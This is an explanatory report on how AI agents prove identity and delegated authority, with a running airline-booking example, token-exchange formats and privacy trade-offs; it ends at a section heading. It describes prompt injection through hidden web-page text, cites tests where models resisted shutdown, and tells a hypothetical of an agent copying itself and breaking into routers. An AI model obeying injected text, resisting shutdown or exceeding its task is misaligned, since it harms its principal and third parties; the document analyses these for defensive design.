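# Identity, delegated authority, proof of task completion and monitoring of binding actions for AI agents

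## What a counterparty needs to know about an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, online services or other agents. Agents buy goods, sign up for services, move money and pass work to other agents. An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It deals with counterparties, such as a shop, a bank or the operator of another agent, who rely on what it does. Businesses have long-standing ways of dealing with human customers and with ordinary software, but neither suits agents well.

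Suppose Ana asks her agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon. She wants a refundable economy flight and a hotel for at most €1,000 in total. Her agent splits the job between two sub-agents, which are agents that receive their task from another agent. One gets up to €400 to find a flight, and the other gets up to €600 to find a hotel. The flight sub-agent contacts a booking agency, whose own agent offers a seat at €380 and orders the ticket from an airline. The airline therefore receives the order from an agent that Ana did not instruct herself, run by a company she may never have heard of.

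Four questions arise before and after that sale.

1. **Whom does the agent act for?** If the payment fails or someone disputes it, the airline and the agency need a person or company to turn to.
2. **What may it do?** Ana agreed to a refundable economy seat. A non-refundable business seat at €390 would fit the flight budget and still break her instruction.
3. **Did it do the task?** A message from the flight sub-agent that the seat is booked is only the sub-agent's word. A booking record from the airline is better evidence. Here Ana is the one who has to rely on somebody else's account.
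4. **How can others notice and trace its binding actions?** A binding action commits the principal or is costly to undo, as paying for the ticket does. Someone has to see it in time to stop it, or be able to follow the charge back to Ana's instruction later.

A counterparty often cannot tell that it is dealing with an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven published stable network addresses and software labels that websites could use to recognise them. Six used software labels like Chrome's and home or local network addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. The index is based on documentation, not tests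 of the agents, so some may disclose more than their makers have documented.

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have gone to court over an agent of this sort. Perplexity's browser, Comet, contains an assistant that shops on Amazon through the user's own account, and Amazon objected that the assistant did not identify itself. On 4 August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges limited the holding to computer-access law and the record before them, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other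 grounds. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court let the ruling stand in September.

Standards bodies have started with an easier case than Ana's. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie that action back to human approval. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. But the proposed project covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which is how the airline would class Ana's agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID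 Foundation, similarly reports that existing methods work for one agent using many tools within a single organisation, but have serious gaps once agents cross between organisations or hand tasks on.

### Identification, authentication, authorization and delegation

The *Glossary* in NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to only one entity in a given context. Identification means presenting such an identifier, as when a request arrives labelled "Ana's travel agent". Authentication means checking that the party presenting an identity controls it, usually by having the party prove it holds a secret. Authorization means deciding whether that party may perform a given action. NIST wrote these definitions for people (a "subject" in the guidelines is a natural person), so applying them to agents stretches their meaning.

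*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else, delegation and impersonation, by what the recipient sees. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the recipient understands that it is acting as a representative with some of the principal's rights. Under impersonation, the recipient cannot tell the agent from the principal, although the standard allows limits on the impersonation's scope and duration. The most familiar case of impersonation is an agent that logs in with its principal's password.

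A purchase can pass any one of these checks and fail the next. Suppose Ana's agent orders the €380 seat directly from the airline. The order carries the agent's identifier, but anyone who has seen that identifier can copy it into their own order, so the airline has identification without authentication. If the sender also proves that it holds the secret registered for Ana's agent, the airline has authenticated the agent. But Ana may have allowed the agent only to compare fares, in which case the order should fail authorization.

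Next, suppose the agent signs in to the airline's website with Ana's password. The airline's authorization check passes because her account may buy tickets. But the airline cannot see that Ana has delegated the task, and it cannot enforce a limit she set for her agent because it does not know an agent is there. South points out that the airline's logs would also be less informative, because many services today record an agent's call in the same way as a user's action.

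Even with properly delegated authority, an agent may book a flight for the wrong Friday, and the airline would still see both names and a valid permission. Budget errors can be harder to notice. If Ana's agent had given each sub-agent the full €1,000 instead of dividing it, a €450 flight and a €620 hotel would each have been within the limit, but Ana would owe €1,070.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and tokens

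Most technical answers to the four questions use the same few cryptographic tools. The first is a pair of mathematically related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. In a sound system, nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

With the private key the owner can sign a message *m*, producing a digital signature *s*. Anyone can then run a check on the public key, *m* and *s*. The check succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that message:

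*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = true or false

If someone changes €380 to €830 in a signed order, verification fails. The airline still needs to know whose public key it is using. It can learn this from a certificate, a statement signed by a body it trusts that the public key belongs to a particular identifier. The airline's confidence then depends partly on how carefully that body checked this.

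NIST notes that signatures do not hide the message or prevent replay, in which an attacker captures a genuine signed order and sends it again. Both copies pass verification, so the sender usually includes a number in each order that it never reuses (a nonce), which lets the airline refuse the second copy.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string that serves as a fingerprint. NIST requires approved hash functions to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a given fingerprint, or two different inputs that produce the same one. Ana's agent could give the booking agency a hash of the agreed itinerary. If they later disagreed about it, either side could hash its copy and compare. A matching hash shows that the document is unchanged, but not who wrote it, which is why systems often sign the hash. A hash also doesn't reliably conceal a short or guessable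 message, such as a price, because an attacker can hash every likely value and look for a match.

A signed token combines these parts. It is a small package of data about identity or permission, signed by an issuer that the recipient trusts. A token for the flight sub-agent might contain:

- the principal (Ana) and the party acting for her (the flight sub-agent);
- the permitted act, buying one refundable economy ticket to Lisbon;
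- a ceiling of €400;
- the service that may accept it, here the booking agency;
- an expiry time.

Such a token is one kind of credential, which is signed data that ties an identifier or a permission to a key. An access token is a credential that sets out what its holder may do at a given service, and until when. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, including a thief who has copied one. Expiry limits the damage. In the standard by Jones and colleagues, a token with a lifetime of 1,800 seconds stops working after thirty minutes. Short lifetimes cause particular problems for agents. A search for a cheap fare may run for hours or days, and South warns that such tasks can outlast the tokens they started with, so somebody has to arrange renewal without giving the agent more power than it needs.

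A valid signature shows that a private key signed a message, but not that the person behind the key wanted the requested action. Agents are more likely than ordinary programs to send validly signed requests that the person did not want.

### How agents differ from programs and employees

An operator can copy an agent at will, so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the concept of an agent instance, which is a model set up for a particular user, with its own interaction history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same product can serve an honest traveller and a fraudster, so an airline learns little from the product's name. Unlike an employee, who has one body and one legal identity, an agent is not a legal entity, and whoever runs one copy can run ten thousand. Chan and colleagues warn of Sybil attacks, in which one person invents many identities to cheat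 a system, and mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming synthetic music through numerous fake accounts.

Agents are also hard to predict. A conventional booking program receives a date from a form and a button click, and South describes such actions as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent may receive a forwarded email thread, a photographed invoice or a spoken remark, and must work out from these what its principal has allowed. The same instruction can lead to different actions on different occasions. This unpredictability makes it hard to follow the security rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to apply that rule when nobody can fully foresee at deployment what an agent will need to do.

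An agent can create sub-agents in the middle of a task. Chan and colleagues observe that tokens issued under OAuth, a common standard for giving one application limited access to another, work service by service and cannot link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it. The hotel and the airline might each hold a valid token but be unable to see that both tokens belong to one trip with one budget. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation means transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task, as well as dividing up the work. They borrow from research on organisations the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. Present models comply with nearly any request that does not trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top of a chain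 can pass through every agent below. Human staff also pass on misunderstandings, but a travel clerk told to book "Lisbon" for a client with meetings in Lisbon, Ohio, might ask which Lisbon was meant.

The most serious difference is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. A language model receives its principal's request and the contents of a web page as the same kind of text, and does not reliably distinguish instructions from information. The attacker can write to the agent (direct injection) or leave the text where the agent will come across it (indirect injection), for example in a web page, where it can be invisible to human visitors. Security researchers showed in 2025 that Comet could execute the contents of a malicious page as commands, and that attackers could use crafted web addresses to extract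 data from services connected to it. Staufer and colleagues found documented vulnerabilities of this type in two of the five browser agents they indexed, and documented defences in only seven of all 30 agents.

A hotel's page might contain hidden instructions for visiting agents to reserve the €900 suite. If the hotel sub-agent follows them, its identifier is still correct, its key is still its own and its signature still verifies. The €600 ceiling in its token blocks the purchase anyway, because the party that checks the ceiling does not depend on the sub-agent's judgement. But if the instructions were to pay €580 to a fraudulent hotel, a check on the amount alone would let the payment through.

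### Three functions of infrastructure for agents

Training can make agents more reliable and harder to deceive, but a counterparty cannot inspect the training of every agent that approaches it. Chan and colleagues argue for agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents. They compare training an agent to training a driver, and infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts. They give infrastructure three functions: attribution, which connects actions and other information to particular agents, their users or other parties; interaction, which shapes how agents deal with others; and response, which detects and remedies harmful actions.

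The four questions map onto these functions unevenly.

| Question | Function | Proposed tools | In the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the agent act for? | Attribution | Binding an agent to a legal identity; agent IDs | The agency can find out that a real person, Ana, stands behind the flight sub-agent |
| What may it do? | Attribution and interaction | Certificates about an agent's permitted autonomy; oversight layers that can reject an action | A monitor refuses a non-refundable fare |
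| Did it do the task? | Mainly interaction | Commitment devices such as escrow, in which a third party holds the money | The agency receives payment once the airline confirms the ticket |
| How can others notice and trace its binding actions? | All three | Agent IDs, oversight layers, incident reports, rollbacks that undo an action | Ana sees a wrong booking, traces it to a sub-agent and has it reversed |

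Proof of completion is the weakest part of this scheme. Chan and colleagues have no separate category for it, and their nearest tool, the commitment device, works only if someone can establish whether the condition for payment has been met. This may be easy for software, because a buyer can test the code, but a contract that pays automatically when a hotel room turns out as described needs a trustworthy source of information about the room. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a property of the task, which they call verifiability, and pair it with reversibility, the degree to which someone can undo the task's effects. Ana's insistence on a refundable fare gives her some reversibility if something else goes wrong.

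An agent's actions can be attributed to Ana without her showing her passport to every website. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold her identity and release it only for a legitimate need, such as a legal claim, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible. They also point out that some tools need wide adoption before they are of much use. An agent ID helps only where others recognise it, whereas a monitor that stops a bad payment is useful to Ana even if no airline knows about it.

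## What counts as one agent and how it proves its identity

An agent ID is useful only if the people who read it agree on what it names. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a recent discussion of this problem at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Engineers there, Flanagan reports, have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. When a request reaches the airline from "Ana's travel agent", the name could refer to any of five things:

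- the model, meaning a particular version of a language model, which thousands of unrelated products may share;
- the software product, which combines a model with instructions, tools and ordinary code;
- the deployment, which is one operator's installation of the product, with that operator's settings and accounts;
- the running instance, which is one copy at work on one task, with its own memory;
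- the principal, here Ana.

If a faulty release keeps buying the wrong fare class, the airline needs to know the product and version to block them. If a payment fails, the airline needs to identify the company behind the deployment, or Ana. An investigator trying to find out why a particular ticket was wrong needs the history of the instance that bought it.

### Copies, replacements and short lives

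Suppose Ana's agent copies its flight sub-agent a hundred times to search a hundred fare sites at once. There is still one model, one product, one deployment and one principal, but a hundred instances. An airline offering one promotional seat per customer should count them as one, but someone looking for the copy that misread a refund rule has to tell them apart.

If copying the sub-agent also copies its €400 token, the hundred copies could spend €40,000 between them while each stayed within its limit. To prevent this, somebody has to count all the purchases against a single total. Giving every copy its own identifier would not limit their combined spending.

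Suppose the operator replaces the agent's model and changes nothing else. The agent's name and key still work. If the airline had raised the agent's purchase limit after a year of trouble-free bookings, the new model gets the higher limit because of bookings the old model made. But the airline wants continuity when it collects a debt, since the same company still has to pay. A sensible arrangement would keep the identifier, state the model version separately, and let any trust based on past behaviour lapse when the version changes.

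The third case is a sub-agent that compares two fares and shuts down after two seconds. No administrator could register it by hand in that time. It has no reputation to protect and no assets to seize, and it will have shut down before anyone asks about it. An identifier helps only if somebody recorded which agent created the sub-agent and what it did, and if no later sub-agent gets the same identifier.

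### Counting agents for liability

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses how the law should count AI agents, and begins with a story set in 2030. A user lets a Claude agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works with a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents that probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The logs list a Claude build that nobody claims, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

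Arbel and colleagues separate two problems of AI identity. "Thin" identity means tying each action of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it, while "thick" identity means sorting the AIs themselves into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals.

They think the law needs thick identity because suing the humans will often achieve little. The humans may be abroad or have no money, and even careful ones cannot foresee or watch every decision an agent makes. Employers cannot watch every employee either, which is why the law can also hold the employee liable. Penalties can change an AI's behaviour only if they fall on whatever has the goals.

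To show why counting agents matters, the paper uses the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if both twins are content as long as either one succeeds, a court has to treat them as a single agent, or they will move their assets to whichever twin it leaves alone.

Copies of a model could resemble either pair. Arbel and colleagues cite Palisade Research's tests of whether models would resist being shut down. Among models that already resisted, resistance increased when researchers told them the computer held their only copy. The effect was fairly small, but it suggests that some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves.

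An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a proposed legal form for a company that humans own and AIs run. It avoids the need to read an AI's goals from outside, which nobody can do reliably. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would have to identify themselves when they register it. The managing AI would hold a private key and could issue narrower tokens to other AIs, such as permission to make purchases up to $100. A public registry would list the A-corp's public keys, so a shop could check a signature in milliseconds. The law would treat anything done with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, even if a subordinate AI exceeded its authority.

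Thin identity follows directly, because every credential leads to a registered owner. Thick identity is supposed to emerge over time. The AIs in charge need money and computing power to achieve anything, and losing a lawsuit takes those away, so they have reason to give broad permissions only to AIs that share their goals. A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and go out of business.

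The proposal handles two of the hard cases well. A hundred copies using one A-corp's credentials count as one defendant with one pool of assets, and a sub-agent that ran for two seconds leaves a token that investigators can trace. The A-corp also remains liable for its debts if its model is replaced. However, the new model may have different goals, and the registry entry would look the same, so a counterparty who relied on the A-corp's past conduct would get no warning.

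The A-corp credential helps less in Arbel and colleagues' own story, where the agents got into routers by entering default passwords. Logging in to a router takes a password, not an A-corp credential, so the break-in need not have left a signature to trace. Arbel and colleagues recognise that voluntary registration would miss accidents between strangers and agents that lie about who they are, so they want the law to require registration and make businesses check it. Anyone could still get into a badly secured router, however. Placing that duty on companies that rent out computing power might work better, because the agents had to run somewhere.

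The prediction about thick identity also remains untested, since no A-corp exists. Arbel and colleagues have built a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but it falls far short of showing that markets will sort AIs into units with coherent goals. Penalties also stop working once an A-corp runs out of money, so a €50,000 claim deters an A-corp with €500 little more than a €500 claim does. Under the proposal, owners would keep limited liability by default, but courts could reach their personal assets when an A-corp has too little capital or serves as cover for fraud. For Ana's airline, the useful part of the proposal is the simpler one, that every key has a registered owner.

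### Proof of identity inside an organisation

Organisations already have good ways to identify ordinary software on their own systems. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, applies these to agents. It treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running piece of software that does a job. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, argues that the industry has the standards it needs but has failed to assemble them. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group has since adopted the draft, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced the July 2026 version described here.

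Suppose that the booking agency's ticketing agent needs to call the agency's own payment service.

1. **The agency names the agent.** Each agent gets exactly one identifier, unique within a trust domain, meaning the systems that rely on the same issuer. A widely used format called SPIFFE joins the name of the trust domain to a path that identifies the workload, here the ticketing agent.
2. **The platform checks what is running.** Before issuing a credential, it gathers evidence about the agent and its surroundings. This can include where the software is running, how it is configured, whether its code matches an approved version, and signed evidence from the hardware. One piece of evidence may be enough for a low-risk agent, while a riskier one may need several. The agent doesn't need a password to get its first credential, because the platform can see which program is asking.
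3. **The platform issues a short-lived credential.** The credential ties the agent's identifier to a public key and must state when it expires. It can be a certificate or a signed token. SPIFFE systems also create a new key pair for each credential.
4. **The agent proves that it holds the private key.** It does this either while setting up the connection or by signing each message.
5. **The platform renews the credential automatically.** It can repeat its checks each time. If the agent has changed in a way that breaks the agency's rules, the platform refuses and the old credential soon expires.

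Renewal would not necessarily detect the replaced model. Kasselman and colleagues treat the language model as an outside service that the agent calls, much like a tool, so a check on the agent's own code could pass even after the model changed. An operator who wants to detect such changes has to add the model's version to the evidence, and may have to rely on the model provider to report it accurately.

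Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. Without that access, the model cannot reveal a key, even if hidden text on a web page instructs it to. The hidden text may still cause the model to request a bad payment, which the surrounding software would then sign with a valid key.

#### What a proxy breaks

Most secure web connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), in which normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS both sides present one, and each proves that it holds the matching private key. If the ticketing agent connects directly to the payment service this way, the service can verify which agent is at the other end, and nobody in between can read or alter the order.

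Large organisations usually put proxies between some of their systems to distribute traffic, filter requests or translate between protocols. Such a proxy often ends the agent's TLS connection and opens a new one to the payment service, which then receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. The proxy can add a note that the order came from the ticketing agent, but the payment service has to trust that the note is accurate. An attacker who controls the proxy can change €380 to €830 or put another agent's name on the order.

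The agent can solve this by signing the message itself. Kasselman and colleagues describe two ways to do so. In one, the agent attaches a small signed token that contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the agent's credential. In the other, HTTP Message Signatures, the agent signs chosen parts of the web request, including a hash of the content. The proxy can pass either signature along but cannot forge it.

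A signed message can be copied, though, and sent over a different connection, so it matters what the signature covers. If an agent signs the order and the path "/payments" but not the server's name, someone who captures the message could send it to another server that uses the same path, and the signature would still verify. Short lifetimes, a named recipient and a record of one-time numbers already used all reduce this risk. Many deployments use mutual TLS and signed messages together.

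#### Why static API keys are a poor substitute

Many developers skip all of this and give the agent an API key, a long string of characters that it sends with every request. Kasselman and colleagues reject static API keys for agents. Like a bearer token, an API key works for anyone who copies it. It also does not identify the agent using it, typically lasts a long time, and is awkward to replace.

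If the agency puts one key into ten agents, the payment service's log cannot show which of them paid for a ticket. If the key leaks, the agency has to replace it in all ten at once, or the thief can keep using it. NIST, in a post that draws on public comments about its concept paper, notes that the same problems have troubled identity systems for decades. Static keys appeal to developers who want an agent running quickly, because they take only a minute to set up.

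According to the IETF's June 2026 minutes, Yaron Sheffer supported adopting the draft but found it more like a "shopping list of standards". He wanted a clearer account of how workload identity fits with OAuth. Another participant asked the authors to make sure it covered chains of agents.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a way for an outside service to handle agents it has not seen before, when they come from platforms that host many agents for each customer. The service decides once to trust the platform, and the platform then signs a statement for each agent, under an identifier that it never gives to another agent. A November revision, which Campbell (2026) co-wrote with engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, specifies that the service should not reject an agent merely because it is new, though the service still decides what the agent may do. The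 two-second sub-agent could then get its credentials without waiting for an administrator. But the proposal is early and exploratory, and it covers only agents acting on their own behalf, so it does not cover Ana's agent, which acts for her.

### Proof of identity between strangers

The airline does not run Ana's agent and cannot inspect the platform it runs on, so it has to rely on someone else's statement about the agent. The important difference between the schemes for the open web is therefore who makes that statement.

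| Scheme | Who vouches | What they vouch for | What the airline still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The agent's operator, through its own internet domain | The request came from a holder of the operator's key | Whether the operator is honest, and whom the agent serves |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | The agent belongs to Visa's programme | Whether Ana wanted this particular ticket |
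| Verifiable credentials | Any issuer | Whatever the credential states | Whether the issuer deserves to be believed |
| Verifiable organisation identifiers | GLEIF, through issuers it approves | A company exists and a named person represents it | Whether the company will pay, and who Ana is |

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare helped start and an IETF working group is developing, uses the HTTP Message Signatures described above. The operator publishes its public keys at a standard location on its domain. The agent signs each request and indicates where the keys are. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature, which confirms that the request came from, for example, OpenAI's agent and not from a program using its name. ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests.

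The method is inexpensive and needs no central authority, but a fraudster can also buy a domain and publish a key. A website can reliably identify and block that fraudster, but only until the fraudster buys another domain. Websites will want lists of operators worth admitting, and whoever keeps a popular list will have considerable power over which agents can use the web. The required signature also need not cover the details of an order, so it may identify who is making a request without proving what they ordered.

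Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, builds on the same kind of signature. Visa, which shops already deal with, approves agents and makes their public keys available. Each signature indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying, and includes a timestamp and a nonce to prevent replay. The agent can also send signed information that helps the shop recognise an existing customer, along with payment details. A small shop may find it much easier to rely on Visa than to judge hundreds of agent makers, but the protocol doesn't help agents outside Visa's programme.

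Ana or her agent can create a decentralised identifier without asking a company for an account. The identifier leads to a document that lists public keys. On its own, the holder can use it only to prove control of a key, and anyone can create many of them. The useful information comes from verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the holder can show to others. Ana's bank might issue one stating that she is an adult customer whose identity it has checked. Her agent could present it to the airline with a signed permission from Ana. The airline would verify both signatures and then have to decide whether it trusts the bank.

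One attempt to turn these parts into a framework for agents was first called Model Context Protocol Identity. W3C's minutes for 7 April 2026 describe a demonstration of it to a group that works on credentials. Two weeks later, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced that the framework, which the foundation had received as a donation, would be called Know Your Agent Operating System.

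The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system of 20-character codes that identify companies and other legal entities. Banks and regulators use the codes to identify the parties to financial transactions. The codes are public, so anyone can quote one, but GLEIF's verifiable version adds a chain of signatures. GLEIF approves an issuer, the issuer checks a company and gives it a credential, and the company's authorised representatives can then obtain credentials for their roles. If one of those representatives signs a credential for the booking agency's agent, the airline can follow the signatures from the agent to the agency and on to GLEIF.

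This would be valuable in the Lisbon trip because it would give the airline a legal entity to pursue, even if it had never heard of the company placing the order. It would not show that the agency is solvent or that the agent stayed within its instructions. McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector to govern them* that the gap between identity and authority is leading GLEIF, the FIDO Alliance (known for its sign-in standards) and others to work on verifiable trust and human approval.

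These schemes can work together. The airline might use Web Bot Auth to recognise the agent's operator, a GLEIF credential to identify the agency, and a credential from Ana's bank to confirm that the customer is real. With each additional credential, the airline also learns more about Ana and the companies she uses.

### Whether accountability requires identified agents

People who want agents to identify themselves usually appeal to accountability. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

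1. When an agent causes a loss, some person or company should have to answer for it.
2. Nobody can be made to answer unless someone can connect the loss to them.
3. The loss came about through an agent, so the connection has to run through that agent.
4. Once the agent has acted, it may be too late to make the connection.
5. Therefore agents should carry proof of identity when they act.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and Flanagan calls help with liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. The second premise has exceptions. If Ana's agent pays in full and the payment cannot be charged back, the airline has little need to find her. A deposit or insurance could also cover a loss without anyone learning who caused it. But money set aside in advance covers only a limited loss, and it may do little to deter someone who plans to cause damage worth more than the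 deposit.

The fourth premise is the strongest. A sub-agent that runs for two seconds leaves nothing behind to question. Arbel and colleagues add that people who use agents have a reason to keep them hard to trace, since any of those people might be held liable. Starting a new copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company. Asking agents to identify themselves only after something goes wrong is therefore unlikely to work.

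The problem is with the conclusion, which doesn't say who has to be identified, or to whom. An airline might need proof that the agent may spend €400, but not need to know that the money is Ana's. Flanagan argues that knowing which software sent a request reveals little about whether to allow it, and that a service can verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it. A theatre does much the same when it admits anyone with a valid ticket.

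Flanagan's other objection is about tracking. Companies already track people across websites, and agents could give them more revealing information. A browsing history might show that someone visited several airlines' sites, while an agent's instructions might show that she needs a flight suited to a medical condition, has a limited budget, and is going to a job interview she wants to hide from her employer. If every service sees the same agent identifier, the services can combine these details, even if none of them knew her name at first.

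One reply is to give each service a different identifier for the same person. OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard, already allows this. An identity provider can calculate the identifier as

*identifier* = Hash(service, Ana's account, secret)

The airline and the hotel get unrelated strings, so comparing them reveals nothing. The secret stops the airline from finding Ana's account by hashing likely names. The airline still recognises Ana's agent when it returns, and the provider can identify Ana from the string if a court orders it to.

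Separate identifiers give Ana only limited privacy, because her name is on both bookings and she probably pays for both with the same card. The provider can also see every service she uses. Separate identifiers also hide a fraudster who cheats the airline on Monday and the hotel on Tuesday, unless the provider notices and acts. Web Bot Auth has a similar weakness for Ana if she runs the agent herself from her own domain, because the signature then points to her wherever the agent goes. If the agent's operator has ten million customers, the signature reveals very little about her.

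Chan and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to leave the name with a trusted intermediary. Arbel and colleagues plan something similar for A-corps and compare it to a credit card, which a shop can check while the bank keeps the link to the cardholder. Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information as possible into tokens and, where possible, using tokens that the receiving service cannot read. The service then asks the issuer whether the token is valid. That keeps Ana's details from the airline, but the issuer may find out whenever her agent tries to buy something. All these methods protect her privacy from shops by giving more information to an intermediary, so her privacy depends largely on what the law lets the intermediary keep and sell.

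Arbel and colleagues would eventually make it mandatory for agents to present a credential whenever they take economically significant actions. People buying things for themselves would face no new checks. That difference could be unfair. Flanagan mentions people who use an agent because a disability makes websites difficult to navigate, and they would need a credential to do what others can do without one.

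The argument for accountability therefore supports requiring a reliable way to reach a responsible person or company, through an intermediary if necessary, after a binding action such as buying an airline ticket. It does not support requiring agents to identify themselves everywhere. The airline needs the passenger's name for the flight in any case. Comparing fares commits nobody to anything, and an airline worried about heavy traffic can limit requests without learning who is making them.

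Even this narrower aim partly conflicts with keeping Ana's activities separate. If the airline and the hotel cannot tell that they have the same customer, neither can notice that their bookings together exceed €1,000. Ana's agent platform or her bank would have to track the total.

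## How authority is passed to an agent and on to other agents

An airline that knows who operates an agent still needs to know what the agent's principal has allowed it to do. Many online services already get this kind of information from ordinary applications through OAuth, which lets a calendar app, for example, read a traveller's itinerary from an airline without the traveller's airline password.

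### From Ana's approval to an access token

Suppose Ana has an account with the booking agency and wants her agent to buy the flight there. The agency runs an authorization server, which asks customers for approval and issues tokens, and a separate ordering service, which accepts those tokens. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the following sequence for agents that act for a user.

1. Ana's agent works out what access it needs. "Arrange a trip to Lisbon" is a task and not a permission, so something has to translate it, and Kasselman and colleagues leave open how.
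2. The agent sends Ana's browser to the agency's authorization server with a request for that access.
3. Ana signs in there, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the request.
4. The server sends the browser back to the agent with an authorization code.
5. The agent presents the code to the server and authenticates itself with its own credential.
6. The server issues an access token, and the agent shows it to the ordering service.

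Ana and her agent each prove their identity to the agency, and Ana's approval connects the two. The sequence covers all three sides of what *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, calls a "triangle of trust", in which each pair among user, agent and service has to establish trust separately.

Ana's agent now wants its flight sub-agent to place the order. It could hand over its own token, but then the sub-agent would have all of the agent's access, and the agency couldn't tell the two apart. RFC 8693, the standard by Jones and colleagues that distinguishes delegation from impersonation, offers a better way, called token exchange. Ana's agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person whose authority is at stake, and an actor token, which represents whoever is going to use it. The server might reply with a token like this:

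```
{
  "iss": "https://login.agency.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.agency.example",
  "sub": "ana-7731",
  "act": {
    "sub": "flight-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "anas-travel-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "book-flight",
  "max_eur": 400,
  "exp": 1796473800
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the server that signed the token, and the audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept it. The subject (`sub`) is Ana. The actor (`act`) is the flight sub-agent, and the actor nested inside it is the agent that held the authority before. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 12:30 UTC on 5 December 2026. `scope` contains labels that each service defines. The standard has no field for a budget, so this example adds `max_eur`, which would have no effect at a service that isn't built to check it.

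Jones and colleagues require the service to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier, nested actors as information. So even if the agency has blocked Ana's travel agent for past misconduct, its ordering service should not refuse the sub-agent's order for that reason. The authorization server has to catch the problem when it issues the token. The optional `may_act` field helps by listing who may become an actor for Ana.

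Impersonation can also easily happen by accident, because the actor token is optional and without it the new token can identify only Ana. Services that do record the agent do so in different places. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in a field called `client_id`, while South mentions `act` or `azp`. McGuinness (2026) proposes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that `client_id` should always identify the registered application, `sub` the person who gave the authority, and `act` whoever is using it.

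If the sub-agent had signed in with Ana's password instead, the agency would see much less.

| | Ana's password | The token above |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account is it? | Ana's | Ana's |
| Who is acting? | Apparently Ana | The flight sub-agent |
| Who gave it the task? | Nothing to see | Ana's travel agent |
| What may it do? | Anything Ana can do | Book a flight for up to €400 |
| Where does the access work? | Wherever Ana uses that password | The agency's ordering service |
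| When does it end? | When Ana changes her password | At 12:30 |
| What has the agency checked? | Someone knew the password | Its own server approved this access |

The token protects Ana only if the agent has no other way into her account. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) calls such other access "ambient authority". Examples are saved passwords and open browser sessions. An agent that controls Ana's own browser may have a €400 token and also be able to use her saved credit card with one click.

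### Separate credentials for user, agent and delegation

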